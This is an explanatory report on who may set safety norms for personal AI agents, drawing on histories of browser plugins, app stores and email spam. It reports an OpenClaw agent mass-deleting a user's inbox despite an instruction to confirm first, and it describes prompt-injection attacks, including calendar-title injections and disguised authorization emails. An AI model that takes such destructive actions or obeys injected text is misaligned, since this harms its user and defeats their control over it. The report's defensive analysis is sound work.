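# Who sets the safety norms for personal AI agents: open projects, platform vendors or regulators

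## Personal AI agents, safety norms and the parties that could set them

A personal AI agent is software that uses a language model to act for one person across that person's files, messages and accounts. A chatbot can help draft a reply to an email. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that an agent can in theory read the message, work out an answer and send it without further help. A safety norm for such software is a shared expectation about what an agent may access or do and how people must secure it. Habits, default settings, technical standards and laws can all sustain a norm. As of December 2026, it is still unsettled who will set the norms for personal agents.

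Suppose a colleague writes to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to Friday, and the user has told the agent to handle such requests. Each step of this small job requires access that always lets the agent do more than the step needs.

| Step | Access the agent needs | What the same access also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read the colleague's mail | Reading the mailbox | Reading every other message, password-reset links included |
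| See whether Friday is free | Reading the calendar | Learning where the user will be, and with whom |
| Move the meeting | Changing the calendar | Deleting events or inventing them |
| Answer the colleague | Sending mail as the user | Writing to anyone in the user's name |

Mail and calendar services usually give an agent access to a whole mailbox or calendar at once, so one that can do its job can also do everything in the last column without malfunctioning.

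### How an agent works

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares OpenClaw, the first personal agent to spread widely, with several similarly built programs and describes the loop they all run. The loop starts with an event, such as a message or a timer going off. The runtime, the ordinary program around the language model, then combines the request, the agent's standing instructions, relevant memories, and descriptions of the available tools and skills into one long text. The model reads this text and writes the next step, such as a call to the calendar tool with Friday's date. The runtime carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model reads it all again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit.

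The model only writes text and doesn't access the mailbox directly. Tools carry out the actions. A tool is a program with a fixed set of inputs that might query a calendar, send an email or run a command on the computer. Tools need stored credentials (passwords, keys or login tokens) to get into the user's accounts. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, memory is a set of text files that carry over from one conversation to the next. These files can store a user's preferences, such as a dislike of Friday afternoons, but a false entry can also keep affecting the agent's behaviour long after the message that planted it.

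Users can also install skills, which are mostly written instructions for a type of task. The model decides which tools to call as it works, so a skill is not a fixed script and can lead to different actions on different occasions. Some skills also include programs.

Agents also differ in where they run. OpenClaw normally runs on a machine that the user controls. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Meta's agent, Muse, as more like a computer on Meta's servers that can control the user's email and calendar. Where an agent runs affects who can make rules for it. Apple or Microsoft can decide what a program on a laptop may open, but they have much less control over a program in someone else's data centre that logs in to the user's mail over the network.

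A permission lets a program use a particular resource, and software records and enforces it. Users of Meta's Muse, for example, choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it, according to the September 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*. A default is the setting that applies when the user changes nothing. By default, Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or buys something. In OpenClaw, approval prompts for commands and sandboxing are both off by default, according to its documentation as of late August 2026.

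Sandboxing, or isolation, means running a program so that it can reach only listed files, programs and network addresses. IronClaw, a security-focused project related to OpenClaw, runs some of its tools this way, while Nvidia's NemoClaw sandboxes the entire agent. Sandboxing protects well against a rogue program that searches the disk. It helps less with the meeting, because even a perfectly sandboxed agent needs access to the mailbox to do its job.

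Instructions do not constrain an agent as reliably as permissions do. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started mass-deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). Nobody had attacked her. Her instruction was just more text for the model to take into account, whereas a restriction on the agent's permissions would have blocked the deletion however the model interpreted that text.

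### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, message or file that a language model mistakes for instructions from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to a phishing scam that deceives the AI. The weakness comes from the agent's loop. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, so the model receives the user's order and a coworker's email as parts of one document.

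*Invitation Is All You Need!*, a paper from August 2025, shows how an attacker can exploit permissions that an agent legitimately holds. The researchers scheduled a meeting with a victim and wrote instructions into its title. When the victim asked Google's Gemini to read out the week's events, it followed those instructions and deleted an event from the calendar. Gemini had a tool for deleting events because users want to delete them. A conventional security hole lets a program do something its permissions forbid, and a patch closes it. Here Gemini acted within its permissions but for the wrong person, so a fix would have to change either the model's judgement or the permission itself.

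Stealing information works the same way. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) simulates almost exactly the meeting task. An agent with access to its user's calendar arranges a time by email, and in the hostile version, the other party's replies contain an injection meant to extract private information. The agent needs no extra powers to leak it, since it can already read the calendar and write to the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Even an ordinary request to move a meeting involves all three.

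The model, or a filter in front of it, can learn to spot some of the malicious messages. Crude injections work much less often than before, but attackers now use messages that read like office mail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one from 2025, a dull note about restructuring materials that mentions in passing that the assistant has full authorization to process employee profiles. It worked half the time in testing.

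In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested how well filters detect emails claiming that an AI assistant already has authority to act. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differ in a single clause. In one version the sender makes this claim; in the other the sender only makes an ordinary request or mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Two widely used detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. An automated attacker that kept adjusting its cover story succeeded against an email assistant 96.7% of the time, compared with under 1% for a fixed set of attacks.

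They also argue, informally, that no fixed rule can solve the problem. Suppose an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. If that is true, confirming serves the user. If it is false, the email is an attack, and the agent cannot tell which from the message alone. A rule against acting on such emails would block honest ones too. The argument seems right for an agent that has only the message, but one that can look up the client or ask its user has a better chance of telling the difference. The argument is also about stopping every attack, and doesn't address how much damage a successful one can do.

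How often attacks succeed depends on the model and the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. The contestants had an advantage over real attackers because they could see the agent's whole conversation before writing their text. Even a 0.5% success rate is concerning, though, because attackers can send more emails for free.

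OpenAI assumes that some attempts to manipulate agents will succeed, and concludes that a system should limit what a manipulated agent can do. Someone has to choose those limits and set them outside the model, through permissions, defaults and isolation.

### How the question arose

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a personal project under a different name. It spread in early 2026, and by May it had more than 360,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, making it the sixth most-starred project there. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, soon found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, which could give strangers every credential the agent used and months of private messages. By May the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities also had over 100 entries for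 OpenClaw. Large companies followed with agents for ordinary consumers. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI announced Dots on September 29. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers and let dots sign in to websites with the user's saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires.

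### What it means to set a norm

"Setting a norm" can mean proposing it first, making it the default for most users, or being able to exclude those who ignore it.

Web encryption, indicated by the padlock in a browser's address bar, shows how different parties can propose, spread and enforce a norm. Netscape, which made an early browser, proposed the method in the mid-1990s. For about twenty years most websites did without it, partly because the certificates it requires cost money and took effort to set up. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began giving certificates away in late 2015, and hosting companies could then switch encryption on for customers who had never asked for it. Browser makers put pressure on the remaining sites. In July 2018 Google's Chrome started to label every unencrypted page "Not secure", a mild form of exclusion, but one that few shops would want.

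OpenClaw recommends isolation as good practice but ships with it off. Its documentation describes a hardened configuration that sandboxes everything and makes the agent's workspace read-only in most cases. The project could do little about people who ignore this advice, since its licence lets anyone copy and change the code.

OpenClaw began as a grassroots project, meaning open software that individuals or volunteers start and largely maintain. A foundation with corporate backers now looks after it. The other obvious candidates to set safety norms are platform vendors and regulators. A platform vendor controls the operating system or browser on which other people's software runs. This gives it a control point, where it can block everyone who does not comply. For instance, an app on Apple's macOS cannot read most of the sensitive data on the machine without a permission called Full Disk Access.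 Regulators can penalize violations, and their rules can in principle bind both open projects and platform vendors.

This three-way split leaves out two important parties. The first is websites and online services, which can refuse an agent at the login page whatever the operating system allows. In the meeting example, the mail provider decides whether an agent can be given permission to read mail without permission to send it. The second is agent makers. Meta and OpenAI do not own the operating system on most of their users' laptops and phones, but they choose the defaults for agents that people use without changing the settings. Some companies hold several of these positions. Google, for example, makes an operating system, a browser, a mail service and an agent.

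### Four norms that may have different setters

Safety norms for personal AI agents cover at least four questions, and a party with power over one may have none over another, so it would be a mistake to look for a single party that sets them all.

The first is access to the device, meaning which of its files, messages and programs an agent may reach. The operating system's developer is in a strong position to set these limits, at least for agents that run on the device.

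Who vets skills is a separate question. A user who installs a skill for arranging meetings has no practical way to know whether its instructions also tell the agent to forward the user's email. The skill registry (the public catalogue from which people install skills) or the agent's maker could check for this, or nobody might. OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, shows security scan results, but a skill whose scan is pending can be installed with only a warning.

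An agent that signs in to a website with its user's saved login may look just like the user to the site. A norm could require the agent to disclose that it is an agent, and could let sites treat it differently once it does. Sites have a lot of leverage over this, while the vendor of the laptop's operating system has little.

The last is liability for harm. If an injected message makes the agent send the user's calendar to a stranger, the user, the agent's maker, the author of a skill or the mail provider could be liable for the loss. Private contracts settle small parts of this question. Eligible purchases that Muse makes through Link, a payment service from Stripe, come with free cover for lost or damaged items, but this does not cover a leaked calendar. OpenClaw's standard MIT licence disclaims all liability. Courts and legislatures are the natural bodies to settle what the contracts leave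 open, but they are usually slow.

### What the evidence can show

Personal agents have not yet gone through a full cycle of norm-setting, so any answer about who sets their safety norms must rely on indirect evidence. Earlier technologies such as browser plugins, email and connected devices show which parties managed to impose rules and what gave them the power to do so. But these cases are too few to estimate probabilities from, and none of those technologies followed instructions in the text it processed. Theories of why control consolidates help identify which features of a case mattered, though they are easy to fit to cases whose outcome is already known.

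Measurements of agents in use can show how many installations are exposed or how many skills are malicious. They are weaker evidence of how many people were harmed, and counts can mislead in either direction. OpenClaw's public list held 647 security advisories on August 27, 2026. The project rightly warns against reading that number as a safety score, because a project that looks harder for flaws and publishes what it finds will have a longer list. Experiments can show that an attack works or that a protection fails under stated conditions. Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in the world.

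Company documents are good evidence of what a default was on a given date and what the company was willing to promise. Meta's statement that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without approval from a separate checking agent describes a design, and testers would need to establish whether the checking agent can be fooled. A law's effect can also differ from its text, and there has been very little time for enforcement to show how much it does for personal agents.

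## Browser plugins and mobile apps: norms set by the owner of the software underneath

Browser plugins and mobile apps run on software that someone else controls, since a plugin needs a browser to load it and an app needs a phone's operating system to start it. Outside developers found ways to build both with little supervision, and some of what they built harmed users. The companies that controlled the browsers and operating systems then changed what their software would load. A personal agent on a laptop depends on the laptop's operating system in much the same way.

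### Plugins that anyone could write

Netscape developed its plugin interface, NPAPI, in 1995, when browsers could display little besides text and pictures. If a page contained a file the browser could not handle, the browser passed it to a plugin that could. Anyone could write a plugin without asking Netscape, and it ran with the user's full permissions on the computer. Video and audio first became common on the web through such plugins, according to *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013), from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Flash, a plugin for animation and games, spread furthest. *Caught in the Game* (2023), a history of browser games, reports that over 98% of browsers had it by 2002.

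Microsoft's rival technology, ActiveX, appeared in 1996. Its controls were in effect plugins that Internet Explorer could download automatically when a page used them, whereas Netscape users had to install each plugin by hand. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, a control could do anything from playing a simple animation to scanning the hard drive or turning off the computer.

### What a signature proved

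Microsoft proposed a remedy called Authenticode in the same year. A software publisher first proved its identity to a certificate authority, usually VeriSign, and received a digital certificate. The publisher then calculated a short fingerprint of the program and signed it with a secret key. When a user's browser downloaded the program, it recalculated the fingerprint and used the public key in the certificate to check that it matched the signed one. If it did, the browser displayed the publisher's name and the user decided whether to go ahead.

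A matching signature meant that the certificate holder had signed this exact file and that nobody had altered it since. Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) concedes that Authenticode doesn't check for bugs or malicious intent. Microsoft argued that publishers would take more care if users could trace them. It also set a fairly strict default, with Internet Explorer 3.0 refusing unsigned code unless the user or an administrator changed the setting.

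Fred McLain, a programmer in Seattle, set out to show how little this protected anyone. He wrote a control called Exploder that waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on some machines, turned off the power. He signed it with a genuine certificate from VeriSign. VeriSign revoked the certificate after several weeks of argument, but this did not help users of Internet Explorer 3.0, which could not check for revoked certificates. Microsoft added the check in version 3.0.1. The default setting may also have failed to block some controls. One user wrote to the WWW Security List, a mailing list, that his browser had displayed a message saying it was blocking Exploder, but his machine had shut down anyway.

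Defenders of ActiveX thought the affair showed that the system worked, since VeriSign had identified the author of a hostile program and withdrawn his credentials. Critics replied that McLain had been open about it, and that someone else could have planted a virus and kept quiet. The critics seem to have had the better argument, because knowing who wrote a program helps only if somebody notices the harm and then acts on it. The O'Reilly text also points out that a signed control, once running, might erase the audit trail leading back to its author.

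VeriSign did not always revoke certificates that were being misused. By 2005 advertisers were using signed ActiveX pop-ups to get unwanted software onto people's computers. *How VeriSign Could Stop Drive-By Downloads* (2005) argues that VeriSign, which issued almost all the certificates used to sign them, could have ended this by revoking those certificates. But VeriSign made its money by selling certificates. In 2001 it had also issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to an impostor, and Microsoft warned that even a security-conscious user might accept software signed with them.

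Twenty invited experts met in Pittsburgh in August 2000 to work out how to use ActiveX safely. Their report, CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), notes that controls ran without a sandbox. The group worried less about deliberately hostile controls than about legitimate ones with flaws, because a web page could call a respectable company's control in a way its author had never expected and use it for an attack. Signatures made this slightly worse, because an old version with a known hole kept its valid signature and an attacker could offer it to new victims under a trusted name. The prompt injection that made Gemini delete a calendar event likewise used a legitimate tool for an attacker's purpose.

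Microsoft could block a control completely with a "kill bit", an entry in the Windows settings database that stopped Internet Explorer from loading that control whatever the user's other settings were, but it had to block controls one at a time. In 2004 an update to Windows XP replaced the pop-up offers with a less insistent bar at the top of the page, and in 2015 Microsoft released a new browser, Edge, without ActiveX. Regulators can also slow such a change. South Korea required a special certificate for online banking, and banks delivered the necessary software through ActiveX, so for years people needed Internet Explorer to use their accounts. The government began to relax the requirement in 2014.

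### Java, Flash and click-to-play

Criminals turned to the plugins that nearly everyone had. In 2012 a program called Flashback infected roughly 600,000 Macs, mostly through a flaw in Java, whose plugin ran small programs inside web pages. *Java Primary Cause of 91 Percent of Attacks* (Kerner, 2014) reports the network company Cisco's finding that Java accounted for 91% of the indicators of compromise it recorded in 2013, meaning that the attacks it observed usually ended in a Java exploit. The figure covers only attacks Cisco saw and doesn't measure how many people lost anything.

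Browser makers settled on click-to-play as the fix. The browser replaces the plugin's content with an empty box, and nothing runs until the user clicks on it. Volunteers had offered this first with Flashblock, a Firefox add-on that did it for Flash in the mid-2000s. In March 2013, Krebs on Security (2013) recommended click-to-play, which was by then built into Chrome, Firefox and Opera, but users still had to turn it on.

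Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, moved towards making click-to-play the default. In October 2012, *Click-to-Play Plugins, Blocklist-Style* (Mozilla, 2012) described combining it with Mozilla's blocklist, a list of plugin versions known to be unsafe. In January 2013, *Putting Users in Control of Plugins* (Coates, 2013) announced that Firefox would extend click-to-play to all plugins except the current version of Flash. Until then, Firefox had loaded any plugin a website asked for unless Mozilla had blocked it. That same month, the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers because of an unpatched flaw. Mozilla and Apple switched the Java plugin off on their users' machines, which the department had no power to do.

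Mozilla exempted Flash because it was popular. Many sites relied on hidden pieces of Flash that users could neither see nor click, and Mozilla explained that blocking them would have confused people. This was reasonable, but it spared from blocking the plugin that attackers would target next. According to Cisco, urgent new Java flaws fell from 54 in 2013 to 19 in 2014, and only one of the ten most commonly exploited flaws of 2014 was in Java. Recorded Future's *Gone in a Flash* found that Flash supplied eight of the ten flaws most often linked to exploit kits, the ready-made attack software that criminals rent, in the first nine months of 2015. Its ranking counts how often online sources connect a flaw with a kit, which is a fair guide to what interested criminals but doesn't measure attacks.

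### Chrome removes the old interface

Google went further than click-to-play on September 23, 2013, when it announced that Chrome would drop NPAPI entirely, calling it a leading cause of crashes and security incidents. Chrome's usage data suggested that few people would miss it, since only six NPAPI plugins had run for more than 5% of users in the previous month. Google temporarily exempted the popular ones, except Java, which Chrome already blocked by default. Fourteen months later, Chromium's *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (2014) gave new usage figures for the same six plugins.

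| Plugin | Share of Chrome users who ran it, September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Facebook | 6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Java | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% |
| Silverlight | 15% | 13.3% | 11% |

Use fell even among the plugins Chrome was still exempting, so the announcement probably persuaded some publishers to move, though others did not. Google ran the phase-out without a vote by Chrome's users or plugin developers. It had hoped to finish by the end of 2014, but it ended the exemptions only in January 2015 and disabled NPAPI by default in April. VentureBeat noted that the April change would also remove extensions that needed NPAPI from Google's store. Businesses could override the block until September 2015, when Chrome 45 removed that option and left no setting that could bring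 the old plugins back.

Flash survived in Chrome because Google had built in a version that used a newer interface. But Apple had never allowed it on the iPhone, and in 2010 Steve Jobs published an open letter that gave security as one of his reasons. *How the Web Tangled Itself*, by Stock, Johns and colleagues, examined archived copies of the 500 most important websites for each year from 1997 to 2016 and found Flash on 48% of them at its peak in 2009 and on about 20% in 2016. The paper attributes the decline partly to browsers that switched Flash off by default and partly to HTML5, a web standard that could do many of the same things without a plugin.

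Adobe, which owned Flash, announced in July 2017 that it would stop distributing the software at the end of 2020. The decision was formally Adobe's, but Microsoft and Google had already said they would phase Flash out of their own products (Vanian, 2017, *How Apple, Microsoft, Google, and Facebook Plan to Eliminate Flash*). Three and a half years of notice was still too short for some, including South Africa's tax authority, which released its own browser in January 2021 so that people could keep filing forms that needed Flash.

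### Extensions and Manifest V3

Browser extensions took over part of the plugins' role. An extension is a small program, written in the same languages as web pages, that changes how the browser behaves. The browser uses permissions to limit what an extension can do. Since 2014, Google has also blocked ordinary installations of extensions from outside the Chrome Web Store in Chrome on Windows, because malicious ones were arriving by other routes.

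In late 2018 Google proposed Manifest V3, a new set of rules for what Chrome extensions can do. The old rules let an extension inspect and cancel any request before the browser sent it. Ad blockers relied on this power, but a malicious extension could use it to read or redirect a user's traffic. Google said in 2019 that 42% of the malicious extensions it had found since January 2018 used the interface that provided this access. Under Manifest V3, an ad blocker instead gives Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. Manifest V3 also bars extensions from downloading and running new code after Google has reviewed them.

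Raymond Hill, who develops the ad blocker uBlock Origin, objected that a fixed list is weaker than a program that can decide on each request itself. The original limit of 30,000 rules was also too small for the lists that blockers already used. Some critics suspected that Google wanted to weaken ad blockers because it makes its money from advertising. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that extensions could still watch requests, though not block them, and that watching is enough to steal data. Google replied that the change would make extensions safer and faster and that it did not want to end ad blocking. It also said it would raise the limits, and it did.

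Google began to switch off old extensions in 2024 and removed the last override in mid-2025. Chrome now runs only a reduced version of uBlock Origin, while Firefox still supports the full one. In 2025, Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos of Goethe University Frankfurt compared old and new versions of four popular ad blockers and found no significant drop in the number of ads and trackers blocked. This suggests that the worst predictions were wrong for typical users on typical sites, but it doesn't settle Hill's complaint, which was largely about what blockers could do when advertisers change tactics.

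### From unofficial iPhone installers to the App Store

Apple began selling the iPhone on June 29, 2007 with no way to install other companies' programs. Steve Jobs told developers to write web pages that behaved like apps. Within weeks hobbyists had found flaws that let them break the phone's restrictions, a practice known as jailbreaking, and a small company called Nullriver offered Installer, a program with a catalogue of unofficial apps. A second catalogue, Cydia, followed in early 2008. In October 2007 the website JailbreakMe could jailbreak a phone through a flaw in how the phone handled images, and it then repaired the flaw so that attackers could not use it. Apple released its own fix the following month.

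The first iPhones had a real security problem because they ran all their main programs with full administrative powers, so a flaw in one exposed everything. The best-known harm came later, in November 2009, when a worm called Ikee spread between jailbroken iPhones whose owners had installed a remote login program and never changed the default password. It replaced the phones' wallpaper with a picture of the singer Rick Astley. A more malicious version soon followed.

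Jobs announced in October 2007 that Apple would let outside developers write iPhone apps after all. He wrote that Apple was trying to open the phone while protecting it from malware, and he praised Nokia for requiring digital signatures that could be traced to a known developer. The App Store opened on July 10, 2008 with about 500 apps. Every app needed Apple's approval and signature and ran in a sandbox, and an iPhone with its restrictions intact would not run anything else. Apple now controlled all three acts of setting a norm, except that the hobbyists had first shown that an app catalogue was worth having.

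App review combines automated checks with human reviewers. Apple reported about 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and 1.9 million rejections. Many rejections concern crashes, misleading descriptions or Apple's business rules, so the total doesn't measure how many apps were dangerous. Review also misses some dangerous apps. In 2013 researchers at Georgia Tech got an app approved that contained deliberate flaws, which let them later rearrange its harmless-looking code into an attack. In 2015 someone circulated XcodeGhost, a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools that added hidden code to every app built with it. According to internal Apple emails that came out in a later lawsuit, 128 million users had downloaded affected apps. Most of the developers who used XcodeGhost didn't know about the hidden code, and their apps carried valid signatures.

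### Path and the permission prompt

In February 2012 Arun Thampi, a developer in Singapore, was inspecting the traffic from the social network Path's iPhone app when he found that it was uploading his whole address book to Path's servers without asking, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. Path's chief executive apologized and deleted the data, and it soon emerged that other popular apps did similar things.

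Apple's guidelines already prohibited apps from sending a user's data without permission. But Apple enforced this rule only through app review, and reviewers could not easily see what an app uploaded. A week after Thampi's discovery, two members of the US Congress wrote to Apple, which said the same day that a future release would require explicit approval. iOS 6, released in September 2012, required the user's permission before any app could read contacts, calendars or photos, and withheld the data from apps that didn't have it.

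Regulators also acted. That same February, California's attorney general made an agreement with six companies that ran app platforms, including Apple and Google, to make sure that apps had privacy policies. She went to the platforms because there were far too many developers to pursue individually. A year later the Federal Trade Commission fined Path $800,000, mainly for collecting data on about 3,000 children, and ordered privacy audits for twenty years. The fine dealt with only one company, unlike the prompt, which applied to every app on the phone.

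### Android's move to run-time permissions

Android took a more open approach from the start. Its users could install apps from anywhere, and developers could publish in Google's store without prior human review. Malware followed, and in March 2011 Google removed more than 50 apps infected with a program called DroidDream from its store, then deleted them remotely from people's phones. The following year it announced an automatic scanner for new apps. Cisco reported that 99% of mobile malware in 2013 targeted Android. That figure compares Android with other systems and doesn't measure the share of phones infected. Google reported that in 2018 harmful apps were present on 0.08% of devices that used only its store and on 0.68% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere.

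Android's early permission system showed users a list of the permissions an app required when they installed it, and they had to accept all of them or do without the app. In experiments, few people read or understood these lists, so the developer of a torch app could get users' locations just by requesting them. In 2013 owners of new phones discovered a hidden screen, App Ops, that let them refuse individual permissions. Google removed the screen that December and said it had released it by accident.

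Android 6, released in October 2015, adopted more or less that idea. An app now had to ask for sensitive access, such as the microphone or contacts, while it was running, and the user could say no and keep the app. The change reached people slowly because phone makers decided when to send out updates. In May 2016, Android 6 was still on less than a tenth of active devices. Apps built for older versions of Android also kept the old all-or-nothing list. Google closed that loophole in 2018 by refusing new apps and updates in its store unless their developers built them for a recent version.

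### Developer verification

In August 2025 Google announced that it would extend its control to apps from outside its store. Under developer verification, certified Android devices, which come with Google's services, will not install an app in the normal way unless its developer has confirmed their identity with Google and registered the app. Certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, reported in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

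Android's developer verification rules took effect on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven participating stores. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, the worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with the same seven stores and expands over several months to every other source. This time Google doesn't need to wait for phone makers to update Android, because the new system service described by Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, installs itself on most devices and checks the registration.

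Google says in its *Android developer verification timeline* that verification is meant to take away the anonymity that bad actors hide behind. When it announced the plan, it said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the open internet than in its store. But the store also scans and reviews apps, so that gap doesn't show how much an identity check alone would achieve. The Keep Android Open campaign objects, as McLain did in 1996, that a government ID doesn't make code safer and that malware authors can register too. Google in 2026 is better placed than VeriSign was in 1996, though, because it can block a banned developer's apps on nearly every device. Making a fraudster find a new identity after each ban may still do some good, even if the check can't show whether a developer's first app is safe.

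The campaign also worries about who will be left out. F-Droid builds and signs many of the apps it distributes, says it cannot make their volunteer authors register, and has called the plan an existential threat. Google has made some concessions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without a fee or an ID. Experienced users can install unregistered apps from a computer or through an "advanced flow", which Keep Android Open breaks down into nine steps, including a restart and a 24-hour wait. Google says these obstacles protect people who are being rushed by a scammer over the phone, and a day's delay would plausibly help, but it will also deter many people who know exactly what they want to install. Google reports that registered apps account for over 99% of installs, but this figure weights apps by popularity, so thousands of small apps could disappear without changing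 it much.

### What an owner's decree can and cannot settle

An owner of the underlying software can end an insecure practice for nearly everyone, and no regulator in these histories did anything comparable. Apple took seven months to require a prompt before apps could read the address book. Microsoft took nineteen years to get from Exploder to a browser without ActiveX, and Flash lasted more than ten years after Jobs's letter. The timing probably depended on what each change would break. A contacts prompt required one tap from users, whereas removing Flash in 2010 would have disabled something on nearly half of the most important websites, and users could have moved to a rival browser that kept it. Browser makers acted decisively once HTML5 offered a replacement and Flash use was already falling. This suggests that platform owners will act early on limits to personal agents that barely inconvenience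 users, but much more slowly to restrict broad access that people have come to rely on.

These rules also applied to code that the owner's software had to load. Android checks an app's developer, but not the written skills that an agent reads later. The phone doesn't have to load an agent that runs in Meta's or OpenAI's data centre.

It is harder to say whether users gained overall. Each insecure plugin that browsers shut out became less of a target, but attackers moved from Java to Flash and then elsewhere. By 2017 only three of the ten most exploited flaws were in Flash, and Recorded Future found that the other seven were in Microsoft products. Nobody has a good estimate of how many attacks disappeared and how many only moved to other targets. The losses are just as hard to add up. Volunteers have had to rescue more than 100,000 Flash games and animations, and there is no record of the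 apps that developers never wrote because Apple would have refused them.

The owners also had their own interests. Apple has taken a commission of up to 30% on many App Store sales, and Google sells the advertisements that extensions block. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) recalls the Path affair while discussing Apple's latest plans to restrict agents, and argues that platform owners are doing regulatory work that lawmakers should do. He doubts that Apple's motive is to protect its own assistant, Siri, but expects Apple to exempt Siri from the permission requests it demands of everyone else, and rivals to find it harder to compete.

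## Email and file sharing: norms without an owner

No company could switch off everyone's mail servers or file-sharing programs, as Google did with browser plugins, because anyone could write one that followed the common protocol. Strangers abused both systems heavily. Email survived, and forging a message from a well-protected sender is now much harder than in the 1990s. Most of the file-sharing programs that exposed people's private documents have disappeared.

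### Mail servers that trusted everyone

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which dates from 1982, when the network was small and its administrators often knew each other. The sending server first gives an "envelope" address, which is where failed deliveries are returned. Then it sends the message itself, including the From line that the recipient sees. The protocol did not require the receiving server to check either address, and the two did not have to match, so anyone could send mail in anyone else's name.

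Many mail servers also relayed messages from anyone to anyone by default, because early messages often travelled through a chain of machines, some linked only by telephone. In the mid-1990s, advertisers began sending these "open relays" a single message with a long list of recipients, leaving the relay's owner to pay for the delivery.

### Volunteers with a blocklist

Paul Vixie and Dave Rand, two internet engineers, started keeping a list of network addresses that sent spam or tolerated it. The list became the best-known product of the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), a nonprofit. By the late 1990s, other administrators' mail servers could consult it automatically. When a server at the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message, the receiving server reverses the order of the address's four parts and looks up 99.2.0.192 under the blocklist's name in the Domain Name System, the directory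 that normally translates website names into addresses. If the lookup returns an answer, the sender is on the list and the receiving server can refuse the message.

If an administrator left a relay open, other organisations might now refuse all mail from its users, including legitimate messages. To fix this, the administrator had to close the relay and ask for removal from the list. Software makers also changed the default. Sendmail, then the most common mail server program, stopped relaying for strangers in a 1998 release. Volunteers had proposed the norm, but it was enforced by many administrators, none of whom owned email, who each chose to consult a list and refuse mail at their own server.

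The people who kept the lists answered to nobody in particular. Alan Brown, who ran a list called ORBS from New Zealand, probed other people's servers without permission, and some administrators complained that the probes continued after they had asked him to stop. The anonymous operators of another list, SPEWS, included large blocks of addresses around a spammer to put pressure on the internet provider, so customers who had sent no spam lost mail too. SPEWS had no formal appeal process, and a Florida lawyer who sued its operators called them "vigilantes of the Internet". Administrators could always drop a list that went too far, but until they did, mail from the addresses on it kept bouncing.

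Spamhaus, which Steve Linford founded in London in 1998, lasted longer. By 2006 its lists protected 650 million email users. That year a US court awarded $11.7 million to e360, a marketing company that Spamhaus had listed, after Spamhaus stopped contesting the case. An appeals court cut the award to $3 in 2011.

Spam remained common after open relays became rare, because spammers moved to hijacked home computers, which could deliver mail directly. Blocklists also did not verify that a message from an unlisted server came from the person named in its From line.

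### The CAN-SPAM Act

The CAN-SPAM Act, which Congress passed in 2003, requires commercial senders to use truthful headers and subject lines, include a postal address, and stop writing to anyone who opts out. But it lets them write to people who never agreed to hear from them, and it overrode stricter state laws, including a California statute that would have required consent. Recipients cannot sue under it, although internet providers and government agencies can.

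The act gave honest companies one set of national rules, and prosecutors won some cases with it. It had little effect on spammers who hid their identity or worked from abroad, and the volume of spam kept growing for years. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advised Congress against a national do-not-email register. Spammers could use the register as a source of working addresses, and the FTC thought it would fail until mail servers could reliably tell who had sent a message.

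### How three checks catch a forged message

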